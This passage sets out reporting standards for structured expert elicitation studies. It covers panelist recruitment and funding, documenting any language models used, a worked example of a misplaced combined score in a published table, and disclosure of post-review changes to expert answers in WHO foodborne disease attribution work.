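- *The people.* Say how the analyst recruited the panelists, who declined or dropped out, who paid for the study, and which panelists have a financial interest in the result.
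- *Any language models.* Give the exact version, prompt, settings, number of runs, training cut-off date and access to tools.

Reporting the accuracy and information scores alongside the combined score lets readers catch mistakes. Nane and colleagues' table gives the optimized *Sarcocystis* pool a combined score of 1.241, which would make it one of the best in the study. The same row lists an accuracy of 0.0000098 and an information score of 0.895, so the combined score, which is their product, should be about 0.000009. The figure 1.241 is the pool's information score over all the questions, and somebody probably copied it into the wrong column.

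The report should also describe every change made after anyone saw the results. In the second WHO study, expert task forces reviewed the preliminary estimates, and the team asked some panelists to reconsider their answers. Some changed them and others defended them. The task forces accepted the panelists' reasons for one group of bacteria but rejected them for *Listeria*, and they removed some outlying answers from the approved results. *World Health Organization attribution of burden of foodborne diseases to transmission pathways* (Pires, Mughini-Gras and colleagues, 2026) presents the reviewed estimates for 29 hazards, while Nane and colleagues report results that include all the panelists' assessments.

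The task forces may have had good biological grounds for these changes, but removing an expert's answer has the same effect as giving that expert zero weight on the question, whatever their seed score. In an AI study, the person who wants an answer removed may work for the developer whose product is being assessed. The report should therefore give the final risk with and without such changes, along with who asked for each change and why.
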